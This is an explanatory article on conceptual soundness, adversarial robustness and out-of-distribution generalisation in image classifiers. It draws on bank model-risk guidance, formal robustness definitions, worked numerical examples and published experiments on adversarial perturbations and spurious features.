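# Conceptual soundness, adversarial robustness and out-of-distribution generalisation in machine learning models

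## What the three properties are and how each is measured

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from fitting adjustable numbers to examples, rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. Much research on the reliability of these models deals with classifiers, which take an input such as a photograph, a chest X-ray or a loan application and return one of a fixed set of answers. Developers usually judge a classifier by its in-distribution accuracy. They hold back part of the data they have collected, train the model on the rest, and count how often it gets the held-out cases right. The "distribution" is the source, with its regularities, of both the training and the held-out cases.

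A model can score highly on that test and still lack any of three properties. It is conceptually sound to the extent that it uses features appropriate to its task, rather than reaching right answers on grounds that have little to do with the task. It is adversarially robust if small changes to an input, made deliberately to get a wrong answer, do not change its answer. It is good at out-of-distribution generalisation if it stays accurate when the data change, as they may when the model is used in another hospital, country or year.

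Some researchers argue that one of the three properties requires another. Whether any of them can hold without the others depends on what each term means and how people test for it.

### Conceptual soundness

*Exploring Conceptual Soundness with TruLens* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2022) defines conceptual soundness as the extent to which a model uses features appropriate for its intended task. A feature is any property of the input on which the answer can depend, such as the outline of an ear, the colour of a background or an applicant's income. Core features determine the correct answer, as the animal does in a photograph of an animal. Spurious features are correlated with the correct answer in the training data but do not determine it. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) cites two well-known cases,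 a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture and another that recognised wolves by the snow behind them. Both classifiers used a shortcut, which is a decision rule that scores well in distribution because it relies on spurious features.

Under this definition, soundness is a matter of degree. A network that relies mostly on the shape of the horse and a little on the tag is sounder than one that relies on the tag alone, and few trained networks are likely to be completely sound or completely unsound. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, word the definition slightly differently, requiring the features to be high-level ones that humans recognise as appropriate.

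The term "conceptual soundness" is older than deep learning and has a history in bank supervision. Banks use models to score credit applicants, value securities and estimate losses, and a faulty model can cost them a lot of money. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, was using the phrase by May 2000. Its bulletin *Risk Modeling* (2000) lists three procedures for validating a model: independent review of its "logical and conceptual soundness", comparison with other models, and comparison of its predictions with later events. The bulletin describes the choice of theory behind a model as partly "a matter of art rather than science".

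In April 2011 the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued joint guidance, known at the Federal Reserve as SR 11-7. Its three core elements of validation were the evaluation of conceptual soundness, ongoing monitoring, and outcomes analysis, which compares a model's outputs with what happened. The OCC (2011) expected validators to evaluate conceptual soundness by reviewing the evidence for the chosen methods and variables, comparing the model with alternative theories, and checking whether the data represented the bank's own portfolio or market. It also included sensitivity analysis in this evaluation, in which validators make small changes to the inputs and check that the outputs stay within an expected range. A machine learning researcher would call that a robustness test, but validators try some plausible small changes, while an attacker searches for the most harmful one.

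On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance. The new version was issued as SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The attached document, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps conceptual soundness alongside outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring. Validators are to assess and document a model's design, its construction and the tests its developers ran. Evaluating the theory may be important for some models, but the agencies wrote that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical for others. This option matters for neural networks, which seldom come with a theory that a reviewer could check line by line. It lets a bank offer evidence about which inputs drive the model's output, which brings the supervisors'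 meaning of conceptual soundness close to that of Datta and colleagues. The new guidance omits the earlier passage on sensitivity analysis.

The revised guidance applies to traditional statistical models and to AI models, except generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) and agentic AI (systems that take actions on a user's behalf), which a footnote excludes as novel and rapidly evolving. The guidance is not enforceable, since the agencies will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. The OCC issued the guidance with a bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), which announced a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. In November 2026 the OCC followed with a framework for its examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026), named after the agency's term for AI. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework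 For "Super Intelligence"* (2026), this framework applies more to generative and agentic systems and sets no new supervisory expectations.

There is no standard numerical measure of conceptual soundness. Banks assess it using documents and test results, while researchers who study neural networks use explanations of the model's answers. Attribution methods score how much each part of an input contributed to the answer, and for images, researchers often display these scores as a heat map over the picture. Counterfactual explainers search for a minimally changed version of the input that would flip the answer, so that a person can compare the two and see what made the difference. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) clusters the heat maps of many inputs, which can reveal a strategy the model uses on only some of them. Experiments are needed to determine how far these tools can be trusted.

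Even a perfect tool would only list the features that a model uses. Someone must still use knowledge from outside the data to judge which of them are appropriate. If every horse photograph in a collection carried the copyright tag and no other photograph did, the tag and the horse would predict the label equally well. We can reject the tag only because we know what the word "horse" means.

### Adversarial robustness

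An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. In the classic case, a classifier labels a photograph of a panda correctly, then labels it a gibbon after someone adds noise too faint for people to notice.

The formal definition concerns one input at a time. Let F be a classifier, x an input written as a list of numbers, and ε (the perturbation radius) the largest change that an attacker is allowed. Mangal and colleagues call F ε-locally robust at x if

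F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

The double bars stand for a norm, a measure of the size of a change. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the size is the largest change to any single number in the list. Under the ℓ2 norm, it is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

An attack radius means little unless its norm is also given. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, each scaled here to run from 0 to 1. An ℓ∞ radius of 0.01 lets an attacker change every number by up to 0.01. If the attacker changes them all by 0.01, the change has an ℓ2 norm of 0.01 × √150,528, or about 3.9, so an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 would forbid it. But that ℓ2 radius would let the attacker change a single number by 0.5, which is fifty times the ℓ∞ limit.

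The definition does not require F(x) to be correct, so a classifier that labels every input "dog" is robust at every input and every radius. Researchers therefore usually report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs at which a model is both right and locally robust. The exact figure is hard to obtain because the complete check is NP-complete for neural networks, so no known method is fast in all cases. Mangal and colleagues cite leading tools that needed as much as five minutes per input to settle up to 80% of cases on one small network.

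In practice, researchers estimate upper and lower bounds on robust accuracy. The upper bound comes from attacks. Projected gradient descent, a standard baseline, calculates how a small change in each number of the input would affect the model's loss (the measure of error that training tries to lower). It takes a step that raises the loss, moves the result back inside the radius if it has strayed outside, and repeats. AutoAttack, a common benchmark, combines four attacks. The share of inputs the model still gets right afterwards is its accuracy under attack. This can overstate robust accuracy but not understate it, because attacks can miss perturbations that would cause errors. A better attack may therefore lower the figure. The same uncertainty applies to models that have undergone adversarial training, in which developers train on inputs perturbed within the radius to raise the loss.

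Certification provides the lower bound by proving that no perturbation within the radius changes the answer at a given input. One method is to limit how fast a network's scores can change. Suppose the winning class leads the runner-up by g, and the network's design guarantees that the lead over any rival class shrinks by at most L per unit of distance the input moves. Then no perturbation smaller than g/L can flip the answer. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs at which the model is right and the proof succeeds. It can understate robust accuracy because the bound L may be loose, causing the proof to fail at an input where no adversarial example exists. Some certifiers instead run the model on many noisy copies of the input and give a guarantee that holds only with high probability. They need so much computation that researchers typically run them on 1% of the validation images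 in ImageNet, a large image collection.

Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly. The best available attack makes it misclassify 300 of those, and a certifier proves 450 of the other 600 safe. Accuracy under attack is then 60% and certified accuracy is 45%. Robust accuracy lies somewhere between the two, because nobody knows whether a stronger attack would succeed on the remaining 150 images.

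People choose the norm and the radius ε before they measure robustness. Mangal and colleagues report the objection that such a limit is both too weak and too strong, because real attackers need not keep to it and because it assumes an attacker with complete control over every number in the input. They reply that resistance to small changes is a minimum requirement, and that a proof needs a simpler stand-in because nobody can formally define when two images mean the same thing. The reply is fair, but the radius is still a proxy for "a change that ought not to matter", and it can be wrong when the conditions of their own theorem fail. Under that theorem, certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy against every attacker within the radius if inputs with different correct labels are at least 2ε apart and the correct label does not change within ε of any input. When inputs with different labels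 are closer than 2ε, even the best model must lose some accuracy to gain robustness.

### Out-of-distribution generalisation

A distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data a model is later given. The mix of cases may change, as when a model trained on photographs from farms is given photographs from city streets. The relation between a feature and the label may change, as when photographs of horses no longer carry a tag that they carried in training. The measuring instrument may also change, so that the same object produces different input values.

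Researchers measure out-of-distribution generalisation directly by comparing a model's in-distribution accuracy with its accuracy on an external test set, which comes from a source that contributed nothing to training, such as another hospital or a later year. A random split of a single collection cannot replace this test, because both parts contain the same shortcut. Delzer and Bender point out that validation and test splits often contain the same spurious correlations as the training data, so average accuracy stays high throughout development and overestimates how well the model will generalise. Accuracy then drops in use, when the spurious feature's distribution changes or the feature disappears.

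Testers can use worst-group accuracy to look for the same weakness using existing data. They group the test cases by label and suspected spurious feature. The horse classifier would have four groups: horses with the tag, horses without it, other pictures with the tag, and other pictures without it. Testers compute the accuracy within each group and report the lowest. A model that relies on the tag does badly on untagged horses, and the lowest score reflects this even if the test set contains few of them.

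If new data contain the same groups in different proportions, and the cases within each group are of the same kind as before, accuracy on the new data cannot fall below the lowest group accuracy, because it is a weighted average of the group accuracies. This guarantee does not cover shifts that change the cases within a group, such as a new camera.

Measuring worst-group accuracy also requires someone to suspect the right feature and label it. Delzer and Bender tested several methods for correcting shortcuts when data are scarce and spurious correlations are strong, including Group DRO, which optimises a model for the group on which its loss is highest. They found that the need for group labels limits many of these methods in practice, because labelling by hand is often infeasible and SpRAy, the automated substitute they used, performed poorly on complex features and severe imbalance. Small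 groups also make the measurement imprecise. If 5% of the images in a test set of 200 lack the usual tag, that group contains only ten images, and a single error changes its accuracy by ten percentage points. Delzer and Bender found that they could not reliably choose between models because such cases were so scarce.

A test of generalisation starts from a given set of new environments. An environment is a body of data generated by its own process, such as the data from one hospital or one camera. No model stays accurate under every conceivable shift, because one such shift would swap the labels. To say that a model generalises is therefore to make a claim about particular environments, some tested and others presumed to resemble those tested.

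### An example with two measurements

An invented example shows how a model can satisfy one definition without satisfying another. The label y is +1 or −1, equally often, and each input consists of a core measurement c and a marker m. The core measurement always equals y. The marker equals 3y in 95% of cases and −3y in the other 5%; it might represent a tag that one clinic attaches to most of its positive cases. The rule sign(c) predicts +1 when c is positive and −1 when c is negative, and the rule sign(m) does the same with m. In distribution, sign(c) is right 100% of the time and sign(m) is right 95% of the time.

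The appropriate feature is c by construction, so sign(c) is completely sound and sign(m) is completely unsound. Rules that combine c and m lie in between. In sign(c + 0.2m), for example, the marker m adds or subtracts 0.6, but c always outweighs it. The rule is therefore always right, and testing ordinary accuracy cannot distinguish it from sign(c).

If an attacker can change each measurement by up to 1.5 (an ℓ∞ radius of 1.5), they can move c from 1 to −0.5 or from −1 to 0.5, so the accuracy of sign(c) drops from 100% to 0%. The attacker can only move the marker from 3 to 1.5, which doesn't change its sign, so the accuracy of sign(m) stays at 95%.

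No rule can exceed 95% accuracy under attack at this radius. The inputs (1, 3) and (−1, 3) have opposite labels, but an attacker can turn either into (0, 3). A rule gives only one answer at (0, 3), so the attacker can make it misclassify one of the two inputs. The same holds for (1, −3) and (−1, −3). The best a rule can do is misclassify only the rarer input in each pair, as sign(m) does. A developer who chose between models by accuracy under attack would therefore pick sign(m), which is optimal by that measure but unsound.

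One could object that a radius of 1.5 is too large, because an attacker who can push c past zero has destroyed the evidence itself. Mangal and colleagues' condition supports this objection, since at radius 1.5 it requires inputs with different labels to be at least 3 apart, and the closest are only 2 apart. At radius 0.5 the condition holds, and sign(c) keeps its 100% accuracy because the attacker can bring c no closer to zero than 0.5. Another rule that uses only c, sign(c − 0.9), is right on every unaltered input, but its accuracy under attack at radius 0.5 is 50%, because an attacker can flip its answer by lowering c from 1 to 0.5. This badly placed threshold counts against the rule's soundness if "using appropriate features" covers how a model uses them. Datta and colleagues would presumably count it, because they regard robustness to small perturbations as a necessary condition of soundness.

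An unsound rule can also lack robustness. If the marker shrinks to 0.3y in 95% of cases and −0.3y in the rest, sign(m) is still right 95% of the time in distribution. But an attacker with radius 0.5 can reverse the marker's sign in every case, which reduces accuracy under attack to 0%.

How well each rule generalises depends on what changes in the new data. If the marker agrees with the label in only 5% of new cases, the accuracy of sign(m) falls to 5%, while that of sign(c) stays at 100%. If the marker agrees with the label in 95% of cases in every external test set, sign(m) passes every one. If a new measuring device adds 2 to c, then c becomes 3 or 1, so sign(c) is always positive and is right half the time.

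On the original data, the worst-group accuracy of sign(m) is 0%, because it is always wrong in the groups where marker and label disagree. This shows its reliance on the marker even in a world where its average accuracy never drops. The worst-group accuracy of sign(c) is 100%, which does not indicate any problem with the new device.

The table below uses average accuracy on new data. A rule counts as robust if the attack does not lower its accuracy, and as generalising if its accuracy is no lower on the new data.

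| Rule | Marker size | Radius (ℓ∞) | New data | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on new data | Sound | Robust | Generalises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sign(c) | 3 | 0.5 | marker agrees in 5% | 100% | 100% | yes | yes | yes |
| sign(c) | 3 | 0.5 | device adds 2 to c | 100% | 50% | yes | yes | no |
| sign(c) | 3 | 1.5 | marker agrees in 5% | 0% | 100% | yes | no | yes |
| sign(c) | 3 | 1.5 | device adds 2 to c | 0% | 50% | yes | no | no |
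| sign(m) | 3 | 1.5 | marker agrees in 95% | 95% | 95% | no | yes | yes |
| sign(m) | 3 | 1.5 | marker agrees in 5% | 95% | 5% | no | yes | no |
| sign(m) | 0.3 | 0.5 | marker agrees in 95% | 0% | 95% | no | no | yes |
| sign(m) | 0.3 | 0.5 | marker agrees in 5% | 0% | 5% | no | no | no |

All eight combinations occur, so under these definitions none of the three properties logically follows from the other two. However, the rules, radii and shifts were chosen freely to fill the table. Whether networks trained on real data show the same combinations is an empirical question.

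## The dog, the cat and the tennis ball: does conceptual soundness require robustness?

In the invented example, sign(c) is sound, and it fails to be robust only when the radius is large enough to erase the core measurement. Datta and colleagues hold that a model that is not robust at small radii cannot be fully sound. Mangal and colleagues, who include four of the same researchers, give the reasoning behind this claim.

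### The thought experiment and the TruLens demonstration

They start from a thought experiment, which they credit to a 2022 work by Klas Leino, a member of both groups. Two classifiers sort photographs of dogs and cats. Both label a photograph of a dog correctly, but when shown a photograph of a cat, the first labels it "cat" and the second labels it "dog". If we could see which parts of the picture mattered most to each classifier's output, we would find that the first used the animal and the second used a tennis ball, which often appeared with dogs in the training data. People don't tell dogs from cats by looking for a ball, so the second classifier was unsound even when it labelled the dog correctly.

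This example illustrates soundness, but it contains no adversarial perturbation. Adding or removing a tennis ball changes many pixels by a lot, so a ball detector could well be robust to small perturbations. In the slides for their demonstration, Datta and colleagues therefore add a third model, with the answers "dog" and "sports car", to illustrate a lack of robustness. They ask which features could explain its prediction. A mistake caused by a faint perturbation can't be attributed to an object like the ball.

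The demonstration took place in December 2021 at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. TruLens is a software library that explains neural networks using gradients, which measure how quickly a network's output changes as each number in the input changes. According to Truera (2021), a start-up that Anupam Datta co-founded, one part of the event used the library to assess conceptual soundness and another covered explanations of robust models. The group compared explanations of models trained with and without a robust objective, which rewards a model for keeping its answer when its input changes slightly. They concluded that robustness is "a key prerequisite for conceptual soundness" and that it makes explanations easier to interpret.

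Six of the seven presenters had made a related claim that August in a tutorial at the KDD conference, *Machine Learning Explainability and Robustness* (2021). They argued that a model's lack of robustness causes many apparent faults in explanations. On this view, a heat map that looks like noise may accurately show that the model responds to noise.

The comparison cannot establish that robustness is necessary, because a single exception would disprove that and an untested model might be one. The two things compared are also inherently linked, since a gradient measures the response to tiny changes and robust training limits that response. Gradient maps could therefore look different after robust training even if the model had not learned to use better features. The claim has to rest on the argument that Mangal and colleagues give for it.

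### The argument

The argument has four steps:

1. A conceptually sound model relies only on features that are appropriate to its task.
2. A sufficiently small perturbation changes none of those features.
3. If a model is not robust, some perturbation of that size changes its answer.
4. Such a model therefore relies on something other than the appropriate features, so it is not sound.

Mangal and colleagues describe the perturbation as "semantically meaningless by construction" and note that it still changes the prediction. They infer that the network has learned and uses some ill-conceived concept.

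The argument is valid if "relies on" means causal dependence. Let a(x) be the list of values that the appropriate features take at an input x. A model F relies only on those features, in the causal sense, if no change to the input can affect its answer without changing a(x). In that case F(x) = h(a(x)) for some rule h. Now suppose that a(x′) = a(x) for every x′ within ε of x. Then

F(x′) = h(a(x′)) = h(a(x)) = F(x),

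which is the definition of local robustness at x.

People often mean something weaker when they say that a model "relies on" the animal in a photograph. They may mean that an attribution method assigns, say, 98% of the score to the animal in a typical photograph. An attacker could still fool such a model, because the remaining 2% may be enough to change the answer in a close case. Or they may mean that the animal accounts for the model's answers on all natural photographs. An attacker could fool this model too, because the attacker's inputs are not natural photographs. Relying on the animal in either of these weaker senses therefore does not imply robustness.

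The claim that small perturbations do not change the appropriate features also cannot hold for every possible input. A long series of changes, each smaller than ε, can turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog. If none of these changes altered an appropriate feature, the two pictures would have the same appropriate features. The claim must therefore apply only to particular inputs, such as natural photographs, and not to the blends between them.

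### When a small change alters a real feature

Mangal and colleagues' theorem on certified accuracy has two conditions that limit how large the radius can reasonably be. They call the first ε-separability. Let F* be the function that gives each input its correct label. A distribution is ε-separable if, for any two inputs x and x′ that it can produce,

F*(x) ≠ F*(x′) implies ‖x − x′‖ ≥ 2ε.

The invented example violated this condition at radius 1.5, where an attacker could turn two differently labelled inputs into the same one.

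This condition compares natural inputs only with one another, so it doesn't guarantee that a perturbation preserves the label. Suppose each input is a single number, natural cats are at 0, natural dogs are at 1, and the correct label is "dog" from 0.4 upward. This distribution is 0.5-separable, but if an attacker moves a cat from 0 to 0.45, the correct label becomes "dog" and a sound model should change its answer. The theorem's second condition, that the correct label stays the same within ε of every natural input, rules out such cases.

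*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) gives evidence that separability is realistic. In four image datasets, the distance between differently labelled images was far larger than the perturbation radii typically used in experiments. The paper also proves that a classifier that is both accurate and robust always exists for separated data. The proof constructs one by taking a score that changes only slowly as the input changes and rounding it to the nearest label.

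Some researchers believe that accuracy and robustness conflict in principle, in which case a highly accurate model could not meet the proposed condition for soundness. Mangal and colleagues reply that one well-known proof of the conflict, by Tsipras and colleagues in 2019, assumes that identical natural inputs can have different labels. Their reply shows that a suitable classifier exists, but not that anyone can train it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) places the difficulty in learning robust classifiers that generalise well, and stresses how much the amount of training data matters.

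Problems arise when developers choose too large a radius. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied invariance adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that people would give them a new label while the model keeps its old answer. One of their examples turns a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels.

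The researchers used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For each of 100 test images, their program searched the training images of other digits for the closest match after a small rotation or shift, then changed the test image towards that match within a set limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand, and 40 people labelled the results. When each pixel could change by at most 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1 (an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4), at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label for 37% of the program's images and 88% of the handmade ones.

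Tramèr and colleagues then tried these images on a model whose designers had proved it to be at least 87% accurate at that radius. On the program's images, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people's new labels only about 60% of the time. On the handmade images, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof correctly guaranteed that the model's answer would not change, but on many of these images it should have changed.

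*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) describes a simple classifier that shows how this can happen. The classifier turns every pixel black or white, depending on whether it is above or below 0.5, and then passes the image to a neural network. The first step removes most small changes, which makes the classifier highly robust under the ℓ∞ norm. The first step also removes any stroke too faint to cross the threshold, so an image that people read as a 1 and another that they read as a 4 can become identical before they reach the network.

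Choosing another norm does not generally solve the problem. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, using a change with an ℓ2 norm of 19. Random noise of the same size was imperceptible. An ideal distance measure would always put inputs with the same label closer together than inputs with different labels. They also proved that finding such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task, because anyone who had it could label a new image by finding the nearest labelled one.

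Mangal and colleagues can accept all of this. They write that nobody should expect a model's output to stay the same after a noticeable change in meaning, and their claim concerns radii too small to cause such a change. But the requirement then depends on the task and the radius. A sound digit classifier must keep its answer when a few pixels become slightly greyer, but change it when altering 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5. A tester needs to know about digits as well as norms to tell where one kind of change ends and the other begins.

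### The right feature, badly measured

A perturbation can slightly alter a relevant feature, for instance by blurring the edge of an ear, without changing the correct label. A model that relies on ears might then make a mistake even if it uses no irrelevant feature such as a tennis ball.

*Adversarial Spheres* (2018) studies adversarial examples in a task designed to isolate them. A classifier must decide which of two concentric high-dimensional spheres a point is on. Only the distance from the centre matters, and there is no background or tag for a model to exploit. Yet even with a test error rate below 1 in 10 million, most points lay very close to one that the model got wrong. The paper hypothesises that adversarial examples result from a small remaining error rate combined with the geometry of high-dimensional data. On this dataset, the only way to make a model much more robust was to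 reduce its test error.

Jacobsen and colleagues built a deliberately flawed classifier for the same task, using spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions. It calculates a point's distance from the centre using only 490 of the 500 coordinates. It is almost 100% accurate on test data, because the ten ignored coordinates usually contribute little. An attacker can exploit them by moving a point around the outer sphere, where the squared distance from the centre is always 1.69. Once the ignored coordinates account for 0.69 of that, the classifier calculates a distance of exactly 1 and assigns the point to the inner sphere.

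In this attack, the classifier's answer changes even though the appropriate feature, distance from the centre, stays the same. The classifier is therefore unsound by the causal test. One could object that it used the right feature but measured it badly, which is a different fault from using the wrong feature.

Mangal and colleagues could best reply that distance over 490 coordinates is a different feature from distance over 500, and an inappropriate one. Their phrase "ill-conceived concept" is broad enough to cover it. This reply is consistent, but it turns every measurement error into a conceptual error, and a bank or hospital that wants to repair a model needs to distinguish the two. To correct the dog classifier, developers could collect photographs of cats with tennis balls. More data of that kind would not help the sphere classifier, which needs its ten missing coordinates. An explanation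 tool might also mark the animal as the important region for a network that measures ears badly, and the reviewer would find nothing wrong.

### What the argument implies for imperfect models

Soundness comes in degrees, but the argument is about perfect soundness. It shows that a model with adversarial examples within a suitable radius is not perfectly sound, but it does not show how far the model falls short. Mangal and colleagues note that ordinary training generally produces networks with adversarial examples, so this conclusion applies to nearly every network in use.

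A robustness test doesn't necessarily rank classifiers by conceptual soundness. Suppose one dog-and-cat classifier uses the animal's shape but changes its answer when an attacker adds faint noise. Another uses the tennis ball and resists the same noise. Only the second passes the robustness test, yet most people would call the first sounder.

Mangal and colleagues also make a more modest claim, that robustness is "a path to" conceptual soundness. A model does become sounder if it stops responding to meaningless noise and nothing else about it changes, but training for robustness may change other things too. Tramèr and colleagues used adversarial training on digit classifiers at ℓ∞ radii from 0 to 0.4. As the radius increased, the models became more robust but agreed less with people about images whose correct label had changed. On images altered within a radius of 0.3 so that people gave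 them a new label, an ordinary network agreed with people 33% of the time, while a network trained to resist perturbations of that size never did. Even models trained at radii below 0.1 did worse than the ordinary network.

A sound model should ignore what is irrelevant and respond to what is relevant. In these experiments, the training that improved the first ability damaged the second. The researchers used one simple dataset because, in 2020, it was the only one on which models had become strongly robust. Models trained to cope with small rotations and shifts as well as noise agreed with people more often, though those trained at large radii still did worse than the ordinary network.

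### Why robustness does not guarantee soundness

A robust model is not necessarily sound. A classifier that labels every input "dog" is robust but uses no features. Jacobsen and colleagues point out that such a classifier is also as vulnerable as possible to invariance adversarial examples, since one can replace the dog with anything and get the same answer. Only a classifier that always gives the same answer can be robust at every input. If a classifier labels a cat and a dog differently, its label must change somewhere along a series of small steps from one to the other, and it is not robust at that point. A sound model therefore cannot be completely robust in any task where different inputs have different correct answers.

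Nobody would deploy such a classifier, and Mangal and colleagues do not claim that robustness is sufficient. But a model can be accurate and robust but still unsound, like the rule in the invented example that used only a large marker. Tramèr and colleagues analyse a similar construction, in which a classifier that uses only a spurious feature resists larger perturbations than any classifier that uses only the core feature can.

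They also identify a spurious feature of this type in real data. In MNIST, the number of pixels brighter than half the maximum is a fairly good predictor of whether a digit is an 8, even under ℓ∞ perturbations of 0.4. They presume that this count has very little to do with being an 8 among handwritten digits in general. They suggest that cleaning a dataset strengthens such links, because it removes the unusual examples that would break them. MNIST's digits, for example, are centred and straightened, and its pixels are almost all black or white.

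Networks that were not trained for robustness can also ignore relevant features. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) reports that one can change the class-specific content of almost any image without changing the network's activations, the internal values from which it calculates its answer. The paper attributes this to classifiers relying on only a few highly predictive features. A test that adds small perturbations and checks whether the answer changes would not detect the problem.

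### Are people swayed by small perturbations?

Since Mangal and colleagues' standard of appropriateness is human judgement, one can ask whether people themselves pass the test.

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence that perturbations of the kind that mislead networks also affect what people perceive. An earlier paper, *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, reports that people can reliably tell what label a machine will give to adversarial images, including handwritten digits, collages of features and patterns resembling television static. Many of those images are plainly strange, so the result provides little evidence about faint perturbations.

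*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* disputes how much the agreement means. Agreement between people and networks was weak and varied greatly between participants and images. It fell to near chance in experiments that controlled for details such as the choice of images and the available answers. Some of the earlier agreement seemed to come from educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour. These findings weaken the case that people and networks see the same things in adversarial images, but they do not show whether a faint perturbation can influence someone looking at an ordinary photograph.

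If an adversarial perturbation can also influence people, there are two possibilities, and both complicate the argument that conceptual soundness requires robustness. The perturbation may contain a trace of a real feature, which people respond to without noticing. In that case it was not meaningless, and a network that responds to it may be using something appropriate. Or the perturbation may contain nothing relevant, in which case people are not perfectly sound classifiers either. This second possibility is less damaging to the argument than it sounds, because soundness comes in degrees for people too, and an influence on perception can be much weaker than a confident switch from "elephant" to "clock", the kind of error that Veerabadran and colleagues describe in networks.

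In either case, people's failure to notice a perturbation does not by itself show that it is meaningless. Testers need some other reason to think that it leaves the relevant features unchanged.

Mangal and colleagues could reply that their standard is what people recognise as appropriate, which may differ from what influences people's judgements. Someone who learned that a faint pattern had swayed her judgement would not cite it as a reason for calling the animal a dog, just as she would not cite the tennis ball.

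## Experiments on what adversarial perturbations exploit

Researchers can test whether adversarial perturbations are meaningless by training a new network on perturbed images. If the perturbations contain nothing relevant, the new network should learn nothing from them that helps it classify ordinary photographs. Researchers have used this experiment and others to develop three accounts of what an attacker exploits: real patterns that people cannot see, accidents of one network's training, and interference between features that a network stores in overlapping form.

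### Predictive patterns that people do not see

According to Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, networks are vulnerable because ordinary training data contain patterns that predict the label well but that a small perturbation can reverse. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it is correlated with the label:

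E[y · f(x)] > 0,

where E stands for the average over the data. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker has chosen the worst allowed perturbation δ for each input:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0.

A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust.

Ilyas and colleagues also analyse a simple case in which each class follows a bell curve. An example with invented numbers shows why training would favour a non-robust feature in such a case. Each input has two independent measurements. The first averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The second measurement's averages are a tenth the size of the first's, but its standard deviation is only a twentieth, so its sign gives the right class 97.7% of the time, against 84.1% for the first.

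The most accurate rule weights each measurement by its mean divided by its variance, which gives the first a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 40. This rule is right 98.7% of the time on unaltered inputs, but an attacker with an ℓ2 radius of 0.2 can shift the second measurement's mean from 0.1 to −0.1, which reduces the rule's accuracy to about 9%. Under an attack of the same size, a rule that used only the first measurement would still be right 79% of the time. Training only for accuracy on unaltered inputs will therefore produce the fragile rule.

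To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues ran the following experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier.
2. For each training image, they chose a target class and used projected gradient descent to find a small perturbation that made the classifier give that class as its answer.
3. They relabelled the perturbed image with the target class.
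4. They trained a new classifier on the relabelled images and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels.

The ℓ2 radius was 0.5. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so a perturbation of this size, spread evenly, changes each number by less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The target class was random in one version of the experiment and fixed for each original class in the other, so that every dog image might have the target "frog". The researchers repeated both versions with a radius of 3 on Restricted ImageNet, which sorts larger photographs into nine broad groups of animals. The table gives the accuracy on ordinary test images.

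| Training images and labels | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed wrong labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The version with fixed wrong labels provides stronger evidence. The new classifier was right on 43.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images, when guessing would have given 10%. It could not have done this by learning from the visible shapes. Images that looked like dogs to a person were labelled "frog" in its training set, so it would have labelled ordinary dogs "frog" and been wrong every time. Learning a quirk of the first classifier would also have failed, because ordinary photographs of frogs would not contain that quirk. The new classifier must have learned something from the perturbations that also occurs in unaltered photographs of frogs.

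The result with random labels has another possible explanation. The visible features start out unrelated to the new labels, so the network could learn from even a faint trace of a visible frog feature in the perturbation. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, attributes at least 23.5 percentage points of an accuracy of 88% to such traces. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they designed the version with fixed labels partly to rule out this explanation. In that version, a visible feature still points to the original class after the attack, so it can only mislead the new network.

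*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) reports a similar result without perturbing any images. Wallace trained a network on images whose labels were all wrong, and it still generalised to the original test set. Wallace therefore sees the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues as one case of a network learning from another's errors. Engstrom and colleagues agree that this happens and explain it in terms of features. If a fairly accurate classifier labels a horse "frog" because the background is green, a new network trained on that label will learn to associate green with frogs, which will help it recognise some real frogs.

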